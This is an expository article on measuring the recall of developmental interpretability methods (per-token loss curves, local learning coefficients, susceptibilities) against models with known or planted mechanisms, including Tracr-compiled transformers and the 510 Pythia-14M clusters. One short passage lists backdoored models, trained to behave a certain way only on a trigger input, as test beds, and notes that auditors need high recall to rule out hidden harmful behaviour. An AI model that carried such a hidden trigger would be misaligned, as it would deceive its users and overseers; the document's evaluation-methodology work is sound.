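# Measuring the recall of developmental interpretability with planted mechanisms

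## What developmental interpretability measures and why recall needs known mechanisms

Developmental interpretability studies the structure inside a trained neural network by examining how that structure forms. Its evidence comes from the loss, the number that training reduces. Researchers watch how the loss changes during training, or they disturb the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and record how the loss responds. The approach took shape in 2023, when AI alignment researchers met specialists in singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe founded that theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count developmental interpretability among six research orientations within mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to explain a network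 by its internal computations.

These researchers hope to find mechanisms, which are parts of a network's computation that each do one identifiable job, such as carrying a digit in addition. The lists of candidates have grown long. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reported 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in Pythia-14M, a small open language model. However good each entry is, the list doesn't show how many patterns were missed.

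### Recall and precision

Suppose a model contains 20 mechanisms and a method reports 15 findings. Twelve of the findings each correspond to a different real mechanism, and the other three are spurious. The method's *precision*, the share of its findings that are real, is 12/15, or 80%. Its *recall*, the share of the model's mechanisms that it found, is 12/20, or 60%.

With enough time, a researcher can measure precision by checking each finding on the list. She reads the text the finding covers, removes the output of the parts of the network that seem responsible (an *ablation*), and checks whether the predictions change as they should. To measure recall, she also needs the total number of mechanisms in the model, which is 20 here. Without that total, she can't tell whether the 12 confirmed findings are all of the model's mechanisms, for a recall of 100%, or 12 out of 1,200, for a recall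 of 1%.

For an ordinary trained model, that number is unknown because nobody has a list of the model's mechanisms. The designers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but Barez and colleagues point out that these choices determine how the model learns without specifying what it learns.

Earlier research supplies a partial list of known mechanisms. For a handful of tasks, people have worked out by hand the *circuit* a language model uses, which is the set of components and connections that carries out a mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses published circuits for four such tasks as reference points, alongside semi-synthetic models whose computation is part of the benchmark. It also tests these references rather than assuming they beat the alternatives. Published circuits are suitable for testing whether a method finds what people found, but they make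 a poor denominator for recall because they leave out any mechanism the human analysts missed. Comparison with a second automatic method has the same problem, because if both methods miss the same mechanisms, their agreement looks like completeness.

How much low recall matters depends on how the method is used. Someone who wants examples of what a model has learned loses little if the method misses half of them. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour relies almost entirely on recall, because finding nothing with a method that has 10% recall is very weak evidence.

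### Following single tokens through training

The methods fall into two families according to where their signal comes from. One of them works with loss curves.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *per-token loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so a researcher can later compute the loss on any token at each checkpoint.

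Loss-curve methods do this for many tokens and group the ones whose losses fall at the same time. The reasoning is that tokens that suddenly become easier together probably depend on the same newly formed mechanism. The average loss curve hides most of these sudden drops. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt improvements happen throughout training but at different times, so they average out to a smooth curve.

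Separating the loss by token still leaves two problems that lower recall. A single token may need several skills, in which case its loss curve bends more than once and doesn't closely resemble any other curve. The model may also learn two unrelated skills at the same time, and the method then merges them into one group and reports one finding instead of two. To address this, Kangaslahti and colleagues also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. The change in a token's loss between two checkpoints is roughly a sum over directions. Each direction contributes the slope of the loss along it times the distance the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. This gives every token one curve per direction, and the method clusters the curves separately for each direction.

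The procedure keeps a limited set of directions in which the average loss has the sharpest curvature at some checkpoint, and drops those that bring no overall decrease in loss by the end of training. If a model learned a mechanism by moving its weights mostly outside that set, the mechanism would have no curve of its own.

### Disturbing the weights around one checkpoint

The other family of methods needs only a single checkpoint. These methods draw many slightly altered copies of the weights and record how the losses change. The idea is that even small changes to important weights make predictions worse, while unused weights can change more without doing so.

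Singular learning theory has a measure of this room, the *local learning coefficient* or LLC, written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting good weight settings. Take a small neighbourhood around the trained weights w₀, and within it collect every setting whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than some tolerance ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it does so as a power:

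V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In general, the right-hand side is also multiplied by a power of −log ε, which changes the volume more slowly than the main term does. A low λ means that a large volume of weights remains even at a strict tolerance. λ is also approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a two-parameter model whose loss is (u + v)². Raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged, because only the sum matters. The loss is below ε when u + v lies between −√ε and √ε, which is a diagonal strip in the plane. The strip's length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood, and its width is proportional to √ε, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The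 LLC is therefore 1/2, although the model has two parameters.

By contrast, both parameters matter separately in the loss u² + v². The good settings form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, and the LLC is 1. Dividing the tolerance ε by 100 removes 99% of the disc's area but only 90% of the strip's.

More generally, a model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Each such direction adds 1/2, a direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction along which it stays constant adds nothing.

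### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues sample instead. They draw weight settings from a *localized posterior*, a probability distribution that favours settings which have low loss and lie close to the trained ones:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖² )

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss over n training examples. The first term in the exponent penalises loss, with a strength nβ that physicists would call an inverse temperature. The second penalises distance from w₀, with a strength γ. The estimate of the LLC is then

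λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w₀) )

with β set to 1/log n. In words: disturb the weights, see how much the loss rises on average, and rescale. For a million examples nβ is about 72,000, so even a tiny average rise counts for something.

The draws come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them slightly back towards w₀, and adds random Gaussian noise. After a warm-up period, the weights it visits serve as approximate draws from the localized posterior. SGLD takes little enough compute to use on large models; *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to a reward model (a network that scores other models' answers) with nine billion parameters.

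A high nβ keeps the draws near the solution and makes the estimate less biased but noisier, while a value that is too low lets the sampler cross into the region around another solution, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. The localization strength γ has to be weak enough for the sampler to explore the volume around the minimum, but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring minima. Lau and colleagues warn that if γ is too strong, the pull towards w₀ overwhelms the slope of the loss, and the draws reflect almost only that pull.

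The strip shows how much depends on this. Ji and colleagues give a formula for the estimate when the loss is a parabola in every direction. Write τ for nβ, r for the typical distance that the localization alone would allow (so γ = 1/r²), and μ for the curvature along each direction. The estimate is

½ · the sum over directions of τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

For (u + v)² the two curvatures are 4 and 0. The formula gives 0.14 with τr² = 0.1, 0.40 with τr² = 1, and 0.499 with τr² = 100, close to the true 1/2. A direction contributes its full 1/2 only when its curvature is well above 1/(τr²). The experimenter's choice of τr² therefore affects which constraints on the weights the measurement detects, and it can miss a mechanism that constrains its weights only weakly.

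Theory alone doesn't establish whether the sampler works. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the existing convergence proofs rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks, whose losses have many flat directions. The practical evidence is better. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply matrices together, and are a rare case where mathematicians can compute the learning coefficient exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on such networks and got the best results from a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight. The sampler may work less well on real language models. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues observed that standard settings caused a large disturbance, moving each weight by several times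 its usual size and altering the model's predictions.

These checks test whether LLC estimates are accurate. They don't measure what share of a model's mechanisms the LLC would detect, because a deep linear network with a known LLC has no list of known mechanisms to compare against. When the LLC changes during training, something about the solution has changed, but one number for a whole model does not identify the computation responsible.

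### Susceptibilities

A finer signal is how one part of a network responds to one piece of data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small external field. Here the field is a small change in the data, such as giving slightly more weight to a particular token y in a particular context x. The *susceptibility* of a component measures, to first order, how strongly the component responds to that change. In a transformer, a component is usually an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP layer, which processes each position separately.

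For a component C and a token y in context x, the definition is

χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

φ(w), the component's *observable*, is the rise in the model's overall loss when only the weights of C move and all the others stay at their trained values. ℓ(w) is the per-token loss on y in context x. L(w) is the mean loss over all the data, and it is subtracted so that a disturbance that raises the loss on every token equally contributes nothing. Cov is the covariance over draws from the localized posterior, and it is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together.

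The formula follows from the thought experiment. If the chosen token takes up a small fraction h of the data, the overall loss becomes (1 − h)L + hℓ, which changes at the rate ℓ − L as h grows. The localized posterior contains the loss in an exponent, multiplied by −nβ, so the posterior average of φ changes at the rate −nβ times the covariance of φ with ℓ − L. Dividing by nβ gives the definition. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use the same construction with other changes to the data in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. In a transformer they trained to simulate grains of material, one susceptibility changed sign as the model learned to handle collisions.

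Suppose four draws disturb a head and raise the overall loss by 1, 2, 3 and 4 hundredths, while the excess loss on a certain closing bracket comes to 0, 2, 4 and 6 hundredths. The two rise together, so their covariance is positive and the minus sign makes the susceptibility negative. Disturbing this head raises the loss on the bracket more than on the average token, as one would expect if the head helps to predict the bracket. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. A positive value suggests *suppression*, where the head makes the token less likely, perhaps by favouring another continuation. Baker and colleagues interpret the signs after subtracting each head's average over all tokens, so each sign is relative to that average.

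Repeating the calculation for every component gives each token a list of numbers, one per component. Tokens with similar lists may share a mechanism, and clustering or principal component analysis can group them. Each finding is therefore a set of tokens with a profile of responses. Since a mechanism is a piece of computation, the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as a match between a finding and a mechanism.

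### The founding hypothesis as a claim about recall

The researchers who proposed developmental interpretability in 2023 built it around phase transitions, sudden changes in a network during training that seem to mark the formation of new internal structure. Their working hypothesis was that *enough* of what a network knows, though not all of it, arises this way for phase transitions to be a sound organising principle, and they listed testing this among their immediate priorities. They also conjectured that most abrupt changes seen in training are phase transitions in the stricter sense of singular learning theory, in which the Bayesian posterior shifts from one region of weight settings to another as data accumulate.

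The word "enough" stands in for a number. For a method that detects mechanisms only through transitions,

recall = (share of mechanisms that form in a transition) × (share of those that the method detects)

If 14 of a model's 20 mechanisms formed abruptly, even a perfect detector of transitions would have a recall of only 70%, and one that caught half of the transitions would have a recall of 35%. The founding hypothesis is that the first factor, the share of mechanisms that form abruptly, is high enough for the programme to be useful, but it doesn't include a figure for that share.

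Later evidence is mixed. If Kangaslahti and colleagues are right that smooth loss curves hide many breakthroughs, the first factor may be larger than the visible jumps suggest. But Ji and colleagues describe a skill in Pythia-1B, matching closing brackets to opening ones, that the model acquired gradually and only in part. Neither group reports a count of everything the model learned, so neither observation gives a proportion.

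One reader of the 2023 proposal defended the focus on transitions differently, arguing that gradual changes give people time to notice and extrapolate, so the danger lies in sudden ones. This partly justifies giving more weight to mechanisms that form suddenly when computing recall, but it assumes that someone is watching the relevant behaviour. A mechanism that acts only on rare inputs could grow slowly throughout training without any visible effect in ordinary use.

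This limit doesn't apply to susceptibilities, because a researcher can compute them at one checkpoint without knowing how the model reached it. But they can reveal a mechanism only if the sampled text includes tokens that depend on it, and only if disturbing some component changes the loss on those tokens differently from the rest.

### Where the denominator comes from

To measure any of this, someone has to know what is in the model before the method runs. Researchers have three main kinds of test model for the purpose:

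- A compiled transformer has weights that a computer program wrote from a readable algorithm, so the experimenter knows each step and where it sits.
- A toy-task model is a small network that learns a problem such as adding numbers or sorting a list (the subject of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025)), for which the experimenter can write down the necessary skills beforehand, although the network may find its own way of carrying them out.
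- A backdoored model is an otherwise ordinary network that someone has trained to show a particular behaviour only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

A compiled model has a full inventory of its mechanisms but looks the least like a network that learned from data. A backdoored model can be as large and messy as the experimenter likes, but its record covers only the mechanisms the experimenter planted. Recall measured on it therefore applies to those mechanisms and gives no direct evidence about the thousands of others that the model learned in training. No study appears to have reported recall over a large set of planted mechanisms of any kind, and the existing partial tests use different criteria for what counts as finding a mechanism.

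## Deciding what counts as a mechanism and what counts as finding it

An experimenter can change the measured recall without changing the model or the method. Counting one mechanism as several increases the denominator, and a stricter criterion for finding one can lower the numerator. The experimenter has to choose both definitions before the experiment, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the ones that give a higher recall.

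### One mechanism or five

Addition with carries looks like a simple case, yet researchers who have taken adding networks apart disagree about how many pieces there are. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, counts two tasks: adding the digits in each position and carrying a one whenever necessary. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, and they count five functions:

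- Base Add gives the last digit of a column's sum and ignores carries.
- Make Carry 1 checks whether a column produces a carry.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether a column adds up to exactly 9, in which case an incoming carry passes straight through it.
- Use Carry 1 adds the previous column's carry to the current column.
- Use Sum 9 passes a carry on through a column that adds up to 9.

Later lists differ again. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) keeps the digit sum and the simple carry, but handles long chains of carries by first sorting columns by whether they definitely carry, definitely don't, or might. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) returns to a list close to the original five.

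Suppose a method applied to such a network finds Base Add and nothing else. Its recall depends on the list:

| What the experimenter counts | Mechanisms present | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Addition as a whole | 1 | 100% or 0% |
| Adding and carrying | 2 | 50% |
| The five functions | 5 | 20% |
| The five functions in each of five columns | up to 25 | about 4% to 20% |

In the first row, the result is 100% if finding a part of addition is enough and 0% if it isn't. The last row may look pedantic, but Quirke and Barez found that their network learned each answer digit semi-independently, with a separate loss curve for each. A method that reports Base Add separately in all five columns gets 5 out of 25. One that merges the columns into a single finding gets 1 out of 25. (The true total is a little below 25, because the units column never receives a carry.)

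Experiments on the network can rule out some of these counts. A sensible test is to count two functions separately if damaging one leaves the other working, or if they formed at different times. Base Add passes this test. When Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one attention head with its average, the loss on questions that need only Base Add rose from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The loss on carry questions also fell later in training than the loss on plain sums. Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9 are harder to separate, because the analysis assigns both to the same head when the network works on a middle digit. Someone who ablates whole heads would count them as one mechanism, but someone who sorts inputs would count two, since 6 + 7 needs Make Carry 1 and 5 + 4 needs Make Sum 9.

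The list should also include only mechanisms the network has, even if the task requires others. This network can add 45 and 55, but it often fails on 445 + 555, where the carry has to travel through several columns. Correct addition requires these long carries, but the network has no reliable mechanism for them. A list copied from a textbook would include one anyway, and would wrongly lower the measured recall of a method that didn't report it.

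The right level of detail depends on the purpose, so an experimenter can publish a nested list, with addition at the top, the functions under it and the columns under those, and report recall at each level.

### Two heads with the same job

Duplicates raise the same problem. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies a small transformer with three million parameters and 16 attention heads. Earlier research had identified the jobs of five of those heads. Two attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two are *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. After "the cat" has appeared once, induction heads help to predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. If a method finds one head of each kind, its recall is 100% when counted by job (three of three) and 60% when counted by head (three of five).

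If a mechanism is a part of the computation that does one identifiable job, the duplicates count once. Barez and colleagues take a compatible view, treating a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism. Counting jobs also keeps the denominator from growing without a clear limit, because the same job can have a great many valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuit discovery in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters returns structurally different circuits that are functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions about the network, that if two sets of connections with little overlap contribute almost equally to the output, a circuit built from either set keeps the model's accuracy on the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that, in small controlled networks, the usual criteria for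 a good explanation failed to single out one answer at any stage of the analysis.

The copies still belong in the record, grouped by the function they share. Ji and colleagues point out that a researcher who removes only one of several components that share a role can miss that role, because the others may compensate. An auditor who wants to switch off a harmful behaviour needs to find every copy, so the relevant figure for her is 60%.

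Some ground truth instead merges separate mechanisms. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), standard circuit discovery scores each connection on every example in a dataset, averages the scores and returns one circuit. If the model processes half of the examples one way and half another way, the procedure still returns only one circuit. Ground truth built this way lists too few mechanisms, so recall measured against it can be too high.

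### Four grades of finding

"Finding" a mechanism can mean at least four things:

- *Detecting* it means establishing that something is there, without necessarily knowing what.
- *Grouping* means picking out the inputs that use it.
- *Locating* means naming the components that carry it.
- *Dating* means saying when in training it formed.

Finding a mechanism can mean detecting it, grouping its inputs, dating it or locating it. These have no fixed order, since a researcher can date a mechanism without locating it, or locate it without dating it. Each therefore needs its own recall figure. A method might detect 15 of a model's 20 mechanisms, group the inputs of 12, date 9 and locate 6, and a single figure would leave out most of this information.

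The signals from the previous section differ in which grades they can support, even when they work perfectly:

| Signal | Detect | Group | Locate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model at many checkpoints | yes | no | no | yes |
| LLC of each component at many checkpoints | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Per-token loss curves | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Loss curves split by direction | yes | yes | a direction in the weights | yes |
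| Susceptibilities at one checkpoint | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Susceptibilities at several checkpoints | yes | yes | yes | to the nearest checkpoint |

The LLC rows have no grouping because the coefficient averages over a dataset. An experimenter can measure it on a particular kind of text, but she does the grouping herself when she chooses the text.

There is one unusually clean test of detection, though it used simple automata, not neural networks. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for machines that read a string once and then accept or reject it. They collected 38,019 automata that gave the same answers on a finite set of test strings. Some of these send accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states, while others mix them. The researchers proved that this separation forces certain blocks of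 a machine's table of susceptibilities to have rank at most 2, meaning that every row in a block is a combination of the same two patterns. In their experiments the converse also held, so the machines with such blocks were exactly the separated ones. The test checks for one property across many machines, whereas recall concerns many mechanisms inside one model, so the result doesn't provide a recall figure. It does show that loss geometry can reveal internal structure that the outputs conceal.

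Per-token loss is the most direct signal for dating a mechanism. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes a typical token whose loss stays on a high plateau, drops within a short interval and settles on a lower plateau. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the drop dates it, and the dates are similar across training runs. But the fit extracts only the dominant drop, so a token that depends on two mechanisms gets only one date, and finding the other mechanism requires different tokens.

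Susceptibilities at several checkpoints come closest to covering all four grades. Wang and colleagues computed them at four points in training, and saw tokens that continue a repeated sequence separate from the rest as the induction heads formed. But four checkpoints over 49,900 training steps can date changes only roughly. The 16 numbers per token also contain less information about location than one might expect. At the end of training, a single direction, along which all the heads respond with the same sign, explained 95% of the variation, leaving only 5% to distinguish one head from another.

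A test of whether a method has located a mechanism should also check that the components it names are specific to that mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their components. Without this check, a method could name the same shared components for every mechanism and score well on all of them. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but much less consistent within a task.

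### A matching rule for clusters of tokens

Many of these methods report clusters of tokens, so the most pressing question is when a cluster counts as a given mechanism. Write K for the set of tokens in the cluster and M for the set of sampled tokens that use the mechanism. Two ratios describe the overlap:

purity = (tokens in both K and M) / (tokens in K)

coverage = (tokens in both K and M) / (tokens in M)

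Suppose 980 of the sampled tokens use a mechanism, and the method reports a cluster of 50 tokens, 49 of which use it. The cluster's purity is 49/50, or 98%, so anyone who reads through it will see a nearly perfect theme and conclude that the method has found the mechanism. But its coverage is only 49/980, or 5%. The other 931 tokens may be in clusters that nobody has connected with this one.

In the opposite case, a cluster of 1,400 tokens contains 931 of the 980. Its coverage is 95%, but its purity is only 66.5%, so a reader might not recognise the theme.

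A workable rule is to count a mechanism as found if some cluster has a purity of at least 80% and a coverage above 50%. Both of the clusters above would fail. These thresholds don't come from any theory, so an experimenter should also show how recall changes as they vary. If clusters don't overlap, requiring coverage above 50% ensures that each mechanism has at most one match, because two clusters can't both contain more than half of its tokens.

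A mechanism's 980 tokens might be split across 20 clusters of 50 tokens, each containing a different 49 of the 980. Together the clusters contain the whole mechanism, but each one fails on coverage. Any merging has to happen before anyone consults the record of planted mechanisms, for instance by joining clusters whose susceptibilities are close. Using the record to pool pure clusters would make recall meaningless, because a method that puts every token in its own cluster would then have 100% purity and 100% coverage of every mechanism.

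Mechanisms that share tokens cause a different problem. Suppose two mechanisms serve 1,000 tokens each and share 600 of them. If a method puts every token into exactly one cluster and the shared tokens all go to the first mechanism, coverage of the second can't exceed 40%, however good the underlying signal is. Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid this by clustering separately for each direction in the weights, so one token can belong to several clusters. But their main score for the carrying skill is still the purity of the best cluster, which doesn't measure coverage.

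When mechanisms overlap, one cluster may also pass the test for two of them. Assigning clusters to mechanisms one-to-one prevents the experimenter from counting it twice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) already uses one-to-one matching to evaluate *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The benchmark uses artificial data with known features and finds the optimal matching between learned and true features. It also computes a uniqueness score, which is the number of different true features that are the best match for at least one learned feature, divided by the number of learned features. If an SAE has ten learned features and the same true feature is the best match for all of them, the score is 10%.

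Purity also needs a comparison with chance. If 60% of the sampled tokens use a mechanism, a random cluster will be about 60% pure, so 80% is only a modest improvement. Base Add is an extreme example because every answer digit after the first depends on it (the first is only a carry), so any cluster of those later digits is 100% pure. Quirke and Barez sorted their training data into non-overlapping sets, one for cases that need only Base Add and others for cases that involve carries. Using those sets as labels makes the purity of a Base Add cluster informative. The labels are part of the matching rule and have to be fixed along with the thresholds.

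### The 510 clusters of Pythia-14M

The largest list of findings from loss geometry comes from Pythia-14M and shows how these choices work in practice. Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 text collections, including code, court opinions, scientific papers, emails and generated mathematics problems, for a total of 780,000 tokens. For each token, they estimated the susceptibility of 32 components, using four sampling runs of 100 draws each. They then rescaled each component's values to a common spread and subtracted each token's average across components to remove the response that all components share.

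Next they linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities and looked for groups with low *conductance*, which is the weight of the links that leave a group divided by the total weight of the links attached to its members. Conductance is near 0 for a well-separated group and near 1 for a random one. The algorithm starts from a randomly chosen token and ranks the tokens around it by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start would visit them. It cuts the ranking at the point where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance. If that group includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the walk is in a dense region without a boundary, and the algorithm discards the group. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. Then it removes the tokens it has processed and starts again, until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

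This produced 510 clusters. Some separate identical tokens by function. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens with a similar function, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

To check whether the loss was responsible for this structure, they also replaced the draws from the localized posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The same algorithm then found only 288 clusters, with a mean size of 567 tokens instead of 976, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

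Gordon and colleagues measured something close to purity. They read 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but a theme describes text, and tokens that share a theme might still depend on different mechanisms.

Coverage is harder to assess, because there is no record of which tokens use which mechanism. A few details suggest that it could be low. Four clusters contain opening angle brackets in HTML or similar code. If one mechanism predicts all of these brackets, each cluster holds only some of its tokens. The 510 clusters have a mean size of 976 tokens, or about 498,000 in total, so more than a third of the sample belongs to no cluster. The minimum cluster size also excludes rare mechanisms. A mechanism that acts on one token in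 50,000 would have about 16 tokens in this sample, and the algorithm would discard even a perfect cluster of them.

### Why the 50.8% match rate isn't recall

To test whether another method finds the same structure, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE features. No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs from three layers of the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and ran the larger model on a window of about 60 tokens around each target token. A feature counted as active if its value at the target token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that window. A cluster counted as matched if one of the strongest features was active in at least 80% of its examples. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) matched. Nearly all the matching features were active less than 5% of the time on examples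 from other clusters.

This rate isn't recall, because its denominator is the number of clusters the method found rather than the number of mechanisms in the model. Deleting the 251 unmatched clusters would raise the match rate to 100%, while recall would stay the same or fall.

The rule also tests only purity, with the feature in the role of the mechanism. It requires that the feature be active on most of the cluster's tokens, but not that the cluster contain most of the tokens on which the feature is active. The cluster of 50 tokens with 5% coverage would probably pass. Several clusters can therefore match the same feature, and many do, so the 259 matches involve fewer than 259 different features. Four clusters of the conjunction "and" share one feature in layer 2. One feature in layer 3 matches at least five clusters with little in common, including the word "Let" at the start of a mathematics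 problem, a LaTeX command and part of an Enron email address.

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the rate. Several SAE features normally fire on the same token, but their algorithm assigns each token to exactly one cluster. A token that follows two patterns may match a feature for only one of them, or end up in a cluster for the other. They take the comparison as evidence that the two methods are consistent, but not that they correspond one to one.

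Even a perfect correspondence with SAE features would not settle recall, because those features are not ground truth. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones, although every design reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. On real language models, SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So an SAE can miss most of the true features, and a feature can look meaningful even if the model doesn't use it. Some of the 251 unmatched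 clusters may therefore reflect real mechanisms that the SAEs missed, especially rare ones, and some of the 259 matches may be with features the model doesn't use.

A reverse comparison would measure what share of the features have a matching cluster, which would at least make the reference list the denominator. It would need SAEs trained on Pythia-14M and run on the same 780,000 tokens. The researchers would have to drop features that never fire in the sample, merge duplicates from different layers, and require coverage as well as purity. The result would depend heavily on which features are counted. The three SAEs have 98,304 features in total, and 259 is 0.26% of that. This isn't a fair estimate, since many of those features may be inactive or redundant and the search recorded at most one feature per cluster, but it shows how much the results in the two directions can differ. The comparison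 would still measure recall of SAE features rather than of mechanisms.

Gordon and colleagues also repeated the clustering on five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358 per model, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. But when they measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters using the larger models' susceptibilities, those clusters were still much better separated than random groups. The larger models evidently respond to many patterns that the clustering misses. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more components, and a model that responds to more patterns may have blurrier clusters.

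Recall appears to fall as models get larger, although the smaller model's recall is unknown. The 1.4-billion-parameter model produced 249 clusters, compared with 510 for Pythia-14M. If both models had the same number of mechanisms, and clusters corresponded to mechanisms equally well in both, the larger model's recall would be 49% of the smaller model's. A model a hundred times larger probably has more mechanisms, which would make the drop steeper.

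## Compiled transformers and models trained to carry a given circuit

Most work with compiled transformers relies on a compiler called Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced in *Tracr* (2023).

### From a program to weights

Tracr takes programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer can. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. Its *selector* specifies which positions each position draws information from, and the aggregate step averages a value over them.

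The main example of Lindner and colleagues is a program called frac_prevs, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` puts a 1 wherever the token is x and a 0 everywhere else.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

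Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph. The input tokens feed is_x, while is_x and the positions feed frac_prevs.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. For inputs of up to three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each variable separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. The variable is_x becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and frac_prevs becomes an attention head. The selector determines where the head attends, and the aggregate step determines what it copies.
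4. It assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects the graph.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the *residual stream*, the vector at each position that all layers read from and add to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and starts with attention, but the head can't do its work until is_x exists. So the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP computes is_x, a head in the second attention layer computes frac_prevs, and the second MLP does nothing. For the input "x a c x", the two variables are:

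| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x (first MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs (second attention layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The ground truth for this model is two mechanisms in two components, plus two components with no function. A method that finds only is_x has a recall of 50%, and one that assigns a mechanism to the second MLP has produced a false positive.

To sort a list, a compiled model first counts, for each token, how many tokens the selector picks out. If the count is w, an attention head computes 1/(1 + w) and the next MLP converts this to w. The head and the MLP together implement one mechanism, so a record that lists components would count it twice.

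### Sampling around weights that nobody trained

A compiled model has no training history, so it has no checkpoints or loss curves. Researchers therefore cannot use the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, track changes in the LLC, or test whether a mechanism formed in a phase transition. The remaining methods sample around a single setting of the weights to estimate the finished model's LLC and susceptibilities.

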